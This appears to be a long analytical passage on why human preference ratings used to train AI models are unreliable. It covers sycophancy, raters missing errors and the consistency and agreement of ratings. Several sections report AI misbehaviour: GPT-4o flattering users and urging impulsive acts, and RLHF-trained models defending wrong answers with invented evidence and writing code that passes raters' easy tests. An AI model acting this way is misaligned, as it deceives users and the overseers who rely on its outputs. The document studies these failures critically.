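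The new model did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in an A/B test, which compared the ratings and usage of a small number of users who tried it with those of other users. Some of the company's expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI's pre-launch tests did not include one for sycophancy. The company chose to rely on the users' approval despite the testers' unease.

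The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday the company began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

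OpenAI gave two explanations within a few days. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In the second, it called the launch "the wrong call" and said it would block future launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it was adding tests for sycophancy.

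The thumbs signal probably contributed, but OpenAI has not published an experiment that removes only that signal, and it called its own account an early assessment. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought that including thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. A more moderate conclusion is that the thumbs data showed what users liked, but the Model Spec already stated that the model should not flatter them, and more votes of the same kind could not have resolved that conflict.

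### How people rate an assistant that takes their side

A thumbs up records a user's reaction to a response but not the response's effect on the user. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured both in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined being someone in a personal conflict taken from a Reddit forum, whose members had judged that person to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either endorsed or criticised the person's behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight turns with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to be sycophantic or not. All participants then rated the response and said how far they felt in the right and how willing they were to apologise or make amends.

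The table shows how much higher or lower the answers were, on seven-point scales, among people who had received the sycophantic version.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair | Rated quality | Likelihood of returning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled AI or human | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
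| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

The live chat had the smallest effects, perhaps because people already have firm views about their own conflicts, but all were statistically significant. Among participants who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault in their messages to the other person, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. Some participants described the sycophantic model as "objective" or "fair" when it was only repeating their own view.

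Each participant saw only one version, as ChatGPT users normally do before giving a thumbs up or down. They could not compare an endorsement with a criticism of the same behaviour, so the higher rating does not mean that they knowingly chose flattery over honesty. Still, a developer who trained on these ratings would reward the version that made people less willing to apologise.

The main weakness of the experiments is that they compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition. This was partly because participants often took neutral responses as quiet approval. People may have disliked the criticism more than they liked the praise.

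Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, provide some evidence for that reading. They tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They told an "objective" version to judge claims on their merits and stay respectful, a mildly sycophantic version to be supportive, and a strongly sycophantic version to agree even if that meant being less accurate. The fourth version had no special instructions. Each of the 200 participants talked with one version about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard.

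On five-point scales, the objective version averaged 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version, and 3.76 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the model with no special instructions. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the uninstructed model, which was already fairly sycophantic. It agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on a set of questions where 50% would be neutral.

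In a separate test, a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer. The objective version ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, the uninstructed model 59.6%, and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%. The participants had little chance to notice this difference, because they were discussing opinions. The objective version may also have sounded colder, and Naveed and Fain cannot separate the effect of its tone from that of its disagreement. In their second study, 198 people revised emails with feedback from the same four versions. An AI grader found no significant difference in the quality of the final drafts, so sycophancy may do little harm on an easy task like this.

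Very strong flattery can lower ratings. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) had people judge responses to conflicts at home and at work, written at five levels from critical to "hyper-sycophantic". Ratings of trust and competence rose from critical to neutral or affirmative responses, then fell as responses became sycophantic. In most conditions, people did not find the most flattering responses any warmer. This pattern could explain why GPT-4o did well in an A/B test and then failed in public, if flattery that pleased users at first became irritating with repetition. OpenAI's remark about short-term feedback suggests something similar, but the company released no data on how ratings changed over time.

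### When raters want the right answer and miss the error

Raters also make mistakes that flattery cannot explain. In another experiment by Sharma and colleagues, crowdworkers chose between a response that corrected a common misconception and one that argued convincingly for it. The crowdworkers had not expressed the misconception, so neither response flattered them. They usually chose the correction, but less often as the misconceptions became harder to recognise.

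The reward model behind Claude 2, trained partly on human choices, made similar mistakes. It scored the false but persuasive response above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the false response, but on the hardest misconceptions the false response still scored higher 45% of the time. Raters may therefore prefer a true response only if it includes a good explanation, which is a problem when the user asked for a short answer.

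*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's errors harder to catch. People judged responses from a model before and after RLHF, on tasks with known answers. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

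The team ran the reading experiment with two reward models, one trained on judgements from people who assessed similar arguments without a time limit and the other on Arena votes. For programming, the team had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests of each problem. This crude standard resembled the students' own checks, which averaged 2.4 simple tests per program.

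| Task and source of reward | Raters' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong responses that raters approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, untimed human judgements | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% to 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

Training raised raters' approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed the share of responses that were correct. In the first row, raters judging the trained model were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance, so the model's arguments were misleading them.

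Raters' comments and the models' responses show how this happened. The reading model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and with arguments that were consistent but false. The programming model wrote less readable programs that passed the raters' tests but failed on harder inputs, and it made fewer of the common mistakes that people check for. Nobody had asked the models to do these things. A model that is rewarded whenever an error goes unnoticed will produce more errors of that kind, even if it has no aim of misleading anyone.

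These experiments used small models that are now several generations old, and 250 questions per task. A stronger model would answer more questions correctly, so raters would have fewer errors to miss, but the remaining errors could be harder to find. The experiments do not show which effect is larger for current models.

### Citations that do not support the claim

A citation seems to make a claim easier to check, because the reader can follow the link. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined whether voters reward citations that support the claims they are attached to. The study's site worked like Chatbot Arena but used models that search the web. In seven weeks it collected 12,652 votes from users who wrote their own prompts.

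The researchers added features of the responses to the Bradley-Terry formula, as Arena does for style. Responses with more citations tended to win (coefficient 0.209). For about 800 conversations, the team used a language model to open each cited page and judge whether it supported the sentence that cited it. The coefficient was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for citations to irrelevant pages. In an otherwise even comparison, one extra unit of either type, on the team's normalised scale, gives a response a 57% chance of winning.

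Miroyan and colleagues describe these results as correlations, and responses with many citations may also have been more thorough. But voters who regularly followed the links should have penalised irrelevant citations, or at least rewarded them much less than supporting ones. The most likely explanation is that few voters opened the cited pages. A developer who trained a model on these votes would reward it almost as much for an irrelevant citation as for a supporting one.

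Voters were slightly less likely to choose responses that cited Wikipedia and slightly more likely to choose ones that cited technical sites, community blogs or social media. The researchers read some of the losing responses and suggest that Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or too out of date for questions about current events. So voters may notice whether a source suits the question even if they do not check what it says.

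### Experts, time and tools

Even perfect judgement would not remove every false response. Sharma and colleagues told Claude 1.3 to agree with users' misconceptions and had it write 4,096 responses to each one. For the hardest misconceptions, the Claude 2 reward model's top-scoring response was sycophantic about 75% of the time. With an ideal judge that always preferred the truth, the figure was still about 25%, presumably because some sets contained no truthful response. Better judging could therefore remove about two-thirds of the failures in this deliberately difficult test.

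Using expert raters is the most obvious way to get closer to that ideal. Hosking and colleagues caught far more factual errors than their crowdworkers did, and OpenAI's expert testers sensed a problem that did not show up in its users' votes. Google reportedly did the opposite, telling Gemini's raters to stop skipping prompts outside their field. But expert raters can miss errors too, as Wen and colleagues' experienced raters did. Search Arena's researchers had three experts judge 100 of its comparisons. Excluding ties, the experts agreed with the users 68% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The experts were not necessarily right when they disagreed with users, because only the user knew what the prompt was for.

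More time should help when the difficulty is in the reading. The passages in Wen and colleagues' reading task averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,800 words. At 250 words a minute, one passage takes about 15 minutes to read, and the raters had three. They must have skimmed the passage or relied on the model's argument. The correct answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so careful readers could settle the questions. However, the experiment did not vary the time limit, so it doesn't show how much each extra minute would help.

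Giving the people who supply the training data more time may not be enough either. The reward model trained on untimed judgements led to a larger rise in raters' errors than the one trained on Arena votes. The two models differed in other ways, so this is not evidence that extra time does harm, but it shows that a developer can collect unhurried judgements and still end up with a model whose errors are harder to catch.

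A checking tool helps only to the extent that raters use it. Hosking and colleagues told crowdworkers to look facts up, but the crowdworkers still missed most of the errors. The programming students could run every program, but they approved many more of the wrong ones after the model was trained, because they typically tried two or three easy inputs and the model had learned to pass easy tests. A fact-checking tool could fail in the same way if raters check only the names and dates in a response, since a model can raise its score by getting those right while its reasoning stays wrong. Varying what raters check and including some difficult checks would make it harder for a model to learn to do this.

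### AI-written critiques and their pull on raters

Sharma et al. and Wen et al. both recommend research into helping human raters, for example with another model. In the case of the doctor's letter, that model might write a critique pointing out that nothing in the letter says the mother can stop taking her tablets. Checking that one claim is usually quicker for the rater than searching the whole response for an unknown error.

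The danger is that raters accept an AI critic's objections without checking them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 100 responses contain a serious error. An unaided rater misses 12 of the 20 and wrongly rejects 5 of the 80 good responses, making 17 mistakes. An AI critic flags 15 of the bad responses and 10 of the good ones. A rater who checks every flag correctly but finds no other errors will make only 5 mistakes, the errors that the critic missed. A rater who believes every flag will miss the same 5 and also reject 10 good responses, making 15 mistakes, only 2 fewer than without help.

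When raters believe the critic, its mistakes also end up in the data. Errors that raters all take from the same critic do not cancel out, as with contractors who secretly use a chatbot. NVIDIA avoided this risk by forbidding its raters to consult a language model, though this also ruled out any help one could have given.

Wen and colleagues' reading task gives some idea of how strongly AI advice can sway raters. The model's argument was, in effect, advice about which answer to choose, and raters had the passage they needed to check it. After the model's training, they still accepted up to 70% of the wrong answers. A critic looks for faults instead of defending a choice. But if a developer trained it on raters' approval of its critiques, it could learn to write convincing accusations for the same reason that the reading model learned to write convincing defences.

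Telling raters that a critique comes from an AI may not protect them from its influence. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people who believed an AI had written a reply trusted it less and rated it lower than people who believed a person had written it, but the reply influenced their view of the conflict just as much. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports the same limitation for explicit warnings. Both results concern personal advice, though, and paid raters who expect errors may be more careful.

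A developer can measure how much critiques sway raters by having them record a verdict before and after reading each critique, and by planting false accusations in some of the critiques. If raters abandon correct verdicts after planted accusations nearly as often as they correct wrong ones after true accusations, they are following the critic without checking its claims. The first verdict is also worth keeping as data because the critic has not influenced it.

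Automatic detection would avoid the influences that sway raters. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small program that checks a model's internal state for signs of deception. The probe had scored 99.3% (guessing gives 50%) at detecting flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them. But it did no better than chance on errors that had arisen through ordinary RLHF.

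## Whether a rating expresses a stable preference

Raters who enjoy a compliment or miss a false claim may still truly prefer one response to the other. Developers usually take this for granted, and their argument for training on ratings has three premises:

1. The rater has a preference between the responses.
2. The task captures that preference.
3. Pooling many raters' answers removes the noise.

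No method of pooling ratings can recover preferences that raters never had or that the task distorted. When one response is plainly worse, it is reasonable to assume that raters have a preference and that the task captures it. For example, raters in a study by Hosking and colleagues nearly always marked down responses written for a different prompt. The assumption is less safe when raters face a question they have never considered, such as whether a chatbot should give its opinion of a celebrity's character.

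Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many ratings of this second kind express either no preference or one that a different wording would have changed. They draw on sixty years of research on surveys and decisions.

### Opinions that form during the question

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported on interviews that asked the same people the same political questions more than once. On several issues, people's earlier answers predicted their later ones so poorly that many might as well have answered at random. Converse concluded that these people had no opinion on the matter. They answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. An answer from someone who holds no view is called a non-attitude.

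Ghafouri and colleagues point out that survey results can change a lot when people may answer "don't know". Few rating interfaces offer this option, and a tie is a poor substitute because a rater who cannot follow either of two medical explanations has no grounds for calling them equally good.

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found a different kind of instability, called preference reversal, in a 1971 study of gambles. In an invented example, one bet offers a 90% chance of $10 and another a 15% chance of $60, so each is worth $9 on average. Many people choose the likely win when they compare two such bets, but put a higher price on the long shot when they value each bet separately. A common explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the size of the prize, while choosing draws attention to the chance of winning.

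In a 1995 article, Slovic concluded from such findings that people often have no complete ranking of the options beforehand. They form a "constructed preference" while answering, based on what the question makes salient. Wording alone can change this preference. For example, people respond differently to a treatment with a 90% survival rate than to one with a 10% mortality rate, although the two figures mean the same thing.

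Non-attitudes and constructed preferences can both make answers unstable, but a constructed preference at least shows what mattered to the person under that wording. A developer can use this information if the model will receive similar wordings. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if a rater picks response A on 75% of occasions, it can be reasonable to train on this as a weak preference. But a single rating looks the same whether the rater had a firm preference, a weak one or none.

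### Four types of answer and four tests

Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four types. The examples in the table are scores that one PRISM rater gave the same response on different occasions.

| Type | What lies behind the rating | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No view | A polite reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A view formed while answering | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
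| Measurement artifact | Confusion or a lapse of attention | A reply that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, perhaps still unsettled | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person: 63 and 85 | Train on it |

They propose four tests of consistency to tell these apart. In a repeat test, the same rater judges the same item again later. A framing test changes only the wording, and an order test swaps the positions of the two responses. The fourth test checks whether a rater takes a coherent position across different items that concern the same value. They count scores within 15 points of each other on a 100-point scale as consistent.

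A rater can pass all four tests without measuring what the developer intended. For example, someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" will consistently rate how comforting the responses are.

### The same response, scored twice

PRISM's participants sometimes sent the same message more than once, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeat ratings. In 136 of 683 pairs of closely matching items (20%), the same person's scores differed by at least 15 points. However, the responses were identical in only 65 of those 136 pairs. In the other 71, the responses differed, so the gap in scores may reflect a difference in quality rather than an unstable preference.

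The same problem probably affects the team's claim that the typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs. An appendix lists 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold, instead of 683, with no explanation for the difference. Many of these pairs presumably compare different responses to the same prompt.

For a stricter test, the team kept the 44 inconsistent pairs in which the prompt, response and model were the same. The scores in these pairs differed by 35 points on average and by as much as 90. The team classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. In one non-attitude, the same rater gave scores of 89 and 15 to an accurate answer about whether people may bury a geocache, a container hidden for others to find.

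Non-attitudes made up 57% of the 44 cases, but this figure doesn't measure how common they are in PRISM as a whole, because the team selected the cases for being inconsistent. Estimating how often ratings are unstable would also require the number of identical items that raters scored alike, which the paper does not report.

The classification also relied on the researchers' judgement of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the item. Ghafouri and colleagues classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar small talk as non-attitudes, and they take this pattern as a sign that their categories are meaningful. But the pattern was close to guaranteed, since they could not imagine a preference about a greeting and classified the cases accordingly. A rater might still have had reasons for their ratings, since a cheerful greeting could seem pleasant once and tiresome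 the third time, or look better next to a bad response than next to a good one.

Only 4 of the 44 cases had moral or political content, where the team thinks invalid ratings matter most. It classified three of these as constructed preferences and one as genuine. PRISM therefore provides much better evidence of erratic scores for small talk than for moral or political topics. Developers have little to learn from small talk, and the team suggests leaving it out of preference data or asking only whether the response is acceptable.

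### The same request in other words

The team ran the framing test on *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), a dataset in which 100 people in the United States each rated 150 prompts from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximum potential harm). The example for the bottom of the scale was a question about the weather in Seattle, and the example for the top was a question about child trafficking. Participants saw only the prompts, so their ratings concern which requests are dangerous, not which responses are good.

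Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched for prompts with similar meanings and found seven pairs. They judged that three of the pairs made the same request in different words. In the 281 cases where the same person had rated both versions, the two scores were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it.

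Gaps of more than 30 points were most common for the reactor prompts (24.2% of raters) and for two prompts about finding security flaws in an app (22.2%). Almost everyone considered two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives harmless, and only 5.0% of raters had gaps that large on them.

These gaps are a framing effect only if the prompts are equivalent, and a single researcher decided that they were. One reactor prompt mentions ignoring alarms, while the other mentions maximising power output. Their average scores were 79.6 and 64.7, so either the wording swayed people or they saw a difference that the researcher considered unimportant. The app prompts give clearer evidence because their averages were almost equal, at 48.2 and 49.3, so the large individual gaps must have gone in both directions. That fits unstable judgement better than a shared reaction to certain words.

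In the remaining four pairs, one prompt was more harmful by the researcher's criteria, but raters scored the milder prompt more than 15 points higher in 7.9% of 392 cases. One person gave 100 to a request for a story about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a request for a more graphic version. The team interprets such reversals as non-attitudes, but says the rater may have misread the scale.

Seven pairs are too few to show how often wording affects ratings in general, even with about 100 people rating each pair. The team's follow-up survey adds little because it had only 15 participants and two pairs of prompts, and its results are hard to reconcile with each other. The team reports an average shift of 17.7 points between wordings, but also that only about 13% of participants (two people) ever changed their score by 15 points or more.

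### Whether consistent raters see more harm

Ghafouri and colleagues also claim that the unstable ratings in PluriHarms lean in one direction, so that pooling would not cancel them out. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each rater and theme

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected in random groups of that rater's scores

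A ratio of 1 means that a rater's scores for one theme vary as much as a random sample of all that rater's scores. Most raters averaged below 1, so their scores within a theme varied less than a random sample would. The half of raters with the lower ratios rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful than the other half did, and the correlation between a rater's ratio and average harm score was −0.65. The team concludes that inconsistent raters are more permissive.

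The ratio is a doubtful measure of inconsistency, because it compares scores for different prompts. Li and colleagues wrote prompts at many levels of harm, so a careful rater's scores should vary within a theme. Suppose one rater scores five self-harm prompts 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, according to how dangerous each request is, and scores five fraud prompts the same way. This rater's ratio is about 1.1, close to that of someone answering at random. Another rater, who ignores how dangerous each request is and gives every self-harm prompt 80 to 90 and every fraud prompt 10 to 20, has a ratio of about 0.01, which counts as excellent consistency.

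The scale's upper limit could also produce part of the link with strictness. In another invented example, a lenient rater scores the prompts in each of three dangerous themes 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, and those in a mild theme 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40. A strict rater ranks the prompts in the same order and wants to score each one 30 points higher. The scale stops at 100, so the strict rater's scores in each dangerous theme are 80, 90, 100, 100 and 100. The average ratio is 0.36 for the lenient rater and 0.25 for the strict one. Without the upper limit, both would be 0.36.

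Dividing by each rater's overall variance removes only some of this effect. It is unknown how much of the −0.65 comes from the ceiling, but repeating the analysis without the prompts that many people scored near 100 could show this. A measure based on repeat ratings of the same prompt would be better still, because a careful rater has no reason to vary between them.

The paper uses the same ratio to reach its best-known figure, that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label on 18.6% of prompts. The team repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote, with a score of 50 as the threshold for harm. Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters changed 17 of the 150 labels compared with drawing from all raters, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. The published figure appears to add the two, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%. If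 so, filtering out the inconsistent half changed 11.3% of the labels.

Even 11.3% would matter to a developer who relied on those labels, but the figure may have little to do with raters' consistency. Li and colleagues aimed to take 64% of their prompts from the middle of the harm range, so many labels are close calls. Keeping only the half of the raters who give higher scores would push some of these over the threshold, whatever made those raters stricter. The paper doesn't report a comparison with random halves of the same size, which would show how many labels change by chance.

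### Noise, carelessness and usefulness

A statistical model can estimate how reliable each rater and each item is, and give less weight to erratic answers. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge such models but make a good case that they don't solve the problem, because different types of instability need different remedies. A developer can drop a non-attitude but needs to ask a better question when a preference is constructed, and a single noise term would hide which one is present. Their further point, that ordinary noise models cannot handle errors that lean towards permissiveness, depends on the doubtful ratio.

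A simpler explanation is that some raters were not paying attention. The team responds that raters who pass attention checks are still inconsistent, and that the inconsistency varies with the content and wording of the prompt. But someone can pass a check and still lose concentration by the 130th prompt, and bored raters might well be most careless about greetings. The team could not predict the inconsistency ratio from age, education, politics or personality, so screening raters by background is unlikely to help. Repeating items early and late in a session would better show how much tiredness matters.

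A developer might also argue that RLHF works, so its data must be good enough, and Li and colleagues have some evidence for this. They had GPT-4.1 predict 50 of a person's ratings from that person's other 100. Its average error was 19.6 points, compared with 25.4 when they gave it the average ratings of all participants instead. The person's own ratings would have helped much less if most ratings were noise. Some of the improvement may only reflect that certain people rate everything highly, and the ratings do not show whether anyone would answer the same way a month later.

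Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how common these problems are in the data developers use, or whether filtering would improve a reward model. To test filtering, a developer could train one reward model on all the ratings, a second without the inconsistent raters, and a third without an equal number of randomly chosen raters. If the second model predicted new choices best, particularly choices that people made the same way when asked twice, the case for filtering would be much stronger.

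### Scores that disagree with choices

Preference reversals suggest that a rater could choose one response in a direct comparison but give the other a higher score. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected two kinds of human judgement for 500 pairs of responses: a score from 1 to 7 for each response, and a direct comparison in which raters could pick one response or call the two equal. The scores and comparisons gave the same result for only 40.6% of the pairs.

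In most of the remaining 59.4%, one format produced a tie and the other a winner (about 45% of all pairs). This can happen when a rater gives two good responses 6 out of 7 but still slightly prefers one of them. The two formats produced opposite winners in about 14% of all pairs, or 34% of the pairs where both produced a winner.

It is also unclear whether the same people supplied the scores and the choices. Bansal and colleagues describe collecting them independently, and in one example they refer to the raters "responsible for rankings" as if they were a separate group. If the raters were different people, differences between them could account for much of the disagreement. When a fourth person judged pairs that three others had already judged in the same format, they agreed 62.7% of the time, with half credit if only one side said "equal". By the same rule, the scores and choices agreed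 63.1% of the time, so changing the format produced about as much disagreement as changing the person.

The rating format had a clearer effect on which model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores from GPT-3.5-Turbo and another on its choices between responses. They used each to pick the best of 64 responses from Alpaca, a small model that, like GPT-3.5-Turbo, is now obsolete. People then judged the picks against responses from a third model. When they compared responses directly, the reward model trained on choices raised Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 points and the one trained on scores raised it by 5.3. When they scored each response separately, the model trained on scores was slightly ahead, with a gain of 5.0 points against 4.3.

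A developer who used choices for both training and testing would therefore have thought choices were twice as good for training, while one who tested with scores would have seen no advantage. The reason is uncertain. According to the paper's summary, people gave denser responses higher scores but cared more about accuracy when choosing. In its worked example, however, the denser response won the comparison and lost points when scored alone.

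### Which response comes first

A rater might also favour whichever response appears first or on the left. Ghafouri and colleagues define a test for this but did not run it. The test shows a rater the same pair in both orders and counts how often they pick the same response. Bansal and colleagues showed GPT-3.5-Turbo both orders and recorded a tie whenever its choice changed. They do not report the same check for people, so neither study shows how strong the effect is in human raters.

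Developers commonly shuffle the order of responses, which stops a habit of picking the first one from favouring any particular model. Shuffling does not recover the information lost to that habit. When the order is random, a rater who always picks the left-hand response gives each response about half the votes, as does a rater who tosses a coin. A developer who records the positions can still identify the first rater, because the left-hand response will win nearly every time.

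### The same choice three days later

The most direct way to test whether a preference is stable is to ask people to make the same choice again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did this in a study of whether users like a chatbot to draw on what it remembers about them. Participants compared pairs of responses to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, where one response used their personal information and the other did not. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

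When participants rated the comparisons a second time, they preferred the same response in 51 of 75 (68.0%). The other 32% may include answers of "about the same" as well as reversals, since both counted as changes. Participants kept the same preference in 73.9% of the 46 comparisons where they had first rated a response "much better", and in 58.6% of the 29 where they had rated it "slightly better". With groups this small, the difference could easily be chance.

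The setting should have favoured stable answers in some ways. Participants knew what they had wanted from their own questions, and the researchers had used an AI model to pick the 15 pairs out of 100 that differed most in their use of personal information. But choosing between very different responses can still be hard. A user may like a travel plan that takes account of a bad knee and also find it unsettling that the chatbot mentioned the knee.

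Leaving ties aside, two different accounts could explain a figure of 68%. Participants might have had a moderate preference in every pair and followed it 80% of the time, so that the two sessions matched in 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of cases. Or they might have had a fixed preference in 36% of pairs and chosen at random in the other 64%, where half the choices would match by chance, adding 32% to make 68%. Every choice contains some information about preference under the first account, but nearly two-thirds contain none under the second. Distinguishing the two would take at least four sessions, or some way of predicting which pairs are unstable, because both accounts predict that 52% of choices would match across three sessions.

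The researchers responded by training and testing their reward model on only the "much better" choices, which left 291 of the 673 pairs in which participants had preferred one response. The model predicted 72.8% of these choices, close to the 73.9% that people themselves repeated. If the coin-toss account is right, a better model could learn almost nothing more from this data, but if people had moderate preferences throughout, a perfect model could reach about 85%. A reward model's accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often raters repeat their own choices.

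Repeat tests are cheap enough for ordinary projects. In an example by Ghafouri and colleagues, five raters each judge 2,000 items at $0.50 per judgement, which costs $5,000. Repeating 5% of the items adds 500 judgements and $250. They recommend placing at least 20 other items between the two showings and using a separate session where possible, so that raters don't just remember their first answer.

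They also recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to raise suspicions about the most erratic raters but not to rank the others. A rater who repeats 80% of choices in the long run could easily score anywhere from 62% to 98% on 20 repeats. All 500 repeats together would estimate the consistency of the whole dataset to within about four percentage points. A developer who found low consistency on one type of prompt could reword the question, add a "cannot judge" button, or stop collecting ratings on prompts people have no view on.

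## Why raters disagree

Raters can disagree with one another even if each would give the same answer every time. One may have missed an error that another caught, they may have read the prompt differently, or they may like different things. Researchers usually combine these disagreements into one measure of agreement, which doesn't distinguish their causes, and treat a low value as a sign of poor data.

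### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two raters gave the same answer. With three raters, researchers usually compare each pair, so a unanimous answer counts as three agreements out of three and a two-to-one split counts as one out of three.

Two people who toss coins between two responses will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

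Chance agreement depends on how often each rater gives each answer. Suppose two raters agree on 70% of pairs and each picks response A half the time. By chance, both would pick A 25% of the time and both would pick B 25% of the time, so chance agreement is 50%. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.40, which means the raters' agreement is 40% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

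Kappa can be low even when raters rarely disagree. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset about how AI agents handle private information, raters marked whether each response leaked something and whether it omitted something. Raw agreement was 78.4% for leaks and 75.8% for omissions, but kappa was 0.558 for leaks and only 0.120 for omissions. Raters marked only 16.5% of responses as omitting anything, and two people guessing at that rate would agree in 0.165² + 0.835², or 72%, of cases. In an extreme example from *PairPref* (2026), two people checked 200 pairs of test items, and one accepted all of them while the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, but kappa was zero because the agreement expected by chance was also 99.5%.

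Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is the average difference between ratings of the same item, and expected disagreement is the average difference between ratings drawn at random from the whole dataset. In the first example, alpha is 1 − 0.30/0.50, again 0.40. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, which suits preference data because each rater usually sees only a few items. Researchers can also choose how much each kind of disagreement counts, so that choosing the same winner but rating it "slightly better" and "much better" counts less than choosing opposite winners. Weighted kappa does the same for two raters. In its common quadratic form, a three-step disagreement on the scale counts nine times as much as a one-step disagreement.

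### Two explanations for the same kappa

A kappa of 0.40 fits at least two different groups of raters. In the first, one response in every pair is better, and each rater picks it 82% of the time. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.82² + 0.18², or about 70%, of cases. In the second group, nobody makes mistakes. The raters all prefer the same response in 40% of the pairs and are evenly split on the other 60%. Raw agreement is then 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.50, which is also 70%.

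Telling the two explanations apart takes at least four raters per pair. With three, both predict unanimous verdicts on about 55% of pairs. With four, the first predicts a two-two split on about 13% of pairs and the second on about 23%.

The right remedy depends on which explanation is true. If raters make errors, a developer can collect more verdicts on each pair, and the majority of five raters will pick the better response about 95% of the time. If people are evenly split on 60% of the pairs, those pairs have no majority preference, and their labels depend on who happened to be asked.

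The cause of disagreement also affects how accurately a model can predict raters' preferences. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, collected 5,651 comparisons of long research reports written by AI systems. Three experts judged each pair and agreed 71.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.428. The researchers treat 71.4% as a practical upper limit on how accurately any model could predict the labels. Their own model reached 65.7%, and they conclude that most of its errors come from genuinely ambiguous pairs.

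This limit is correct if experts were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, since the best possible model would then match 71.4% of the majority labels. But if each pair had a better report and each expert picked it 83% of the time, the majority of three would be right 92% of the time, and a perfect model would match that share of the labels. Kappa was higher for law (0.503) and for science and technology (0.476) than for daily life (0.371) or the arts (0.348), so taste probably explains some of the disagreement, though it is unclear from these figures how much.

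### Agreement in the main datasets

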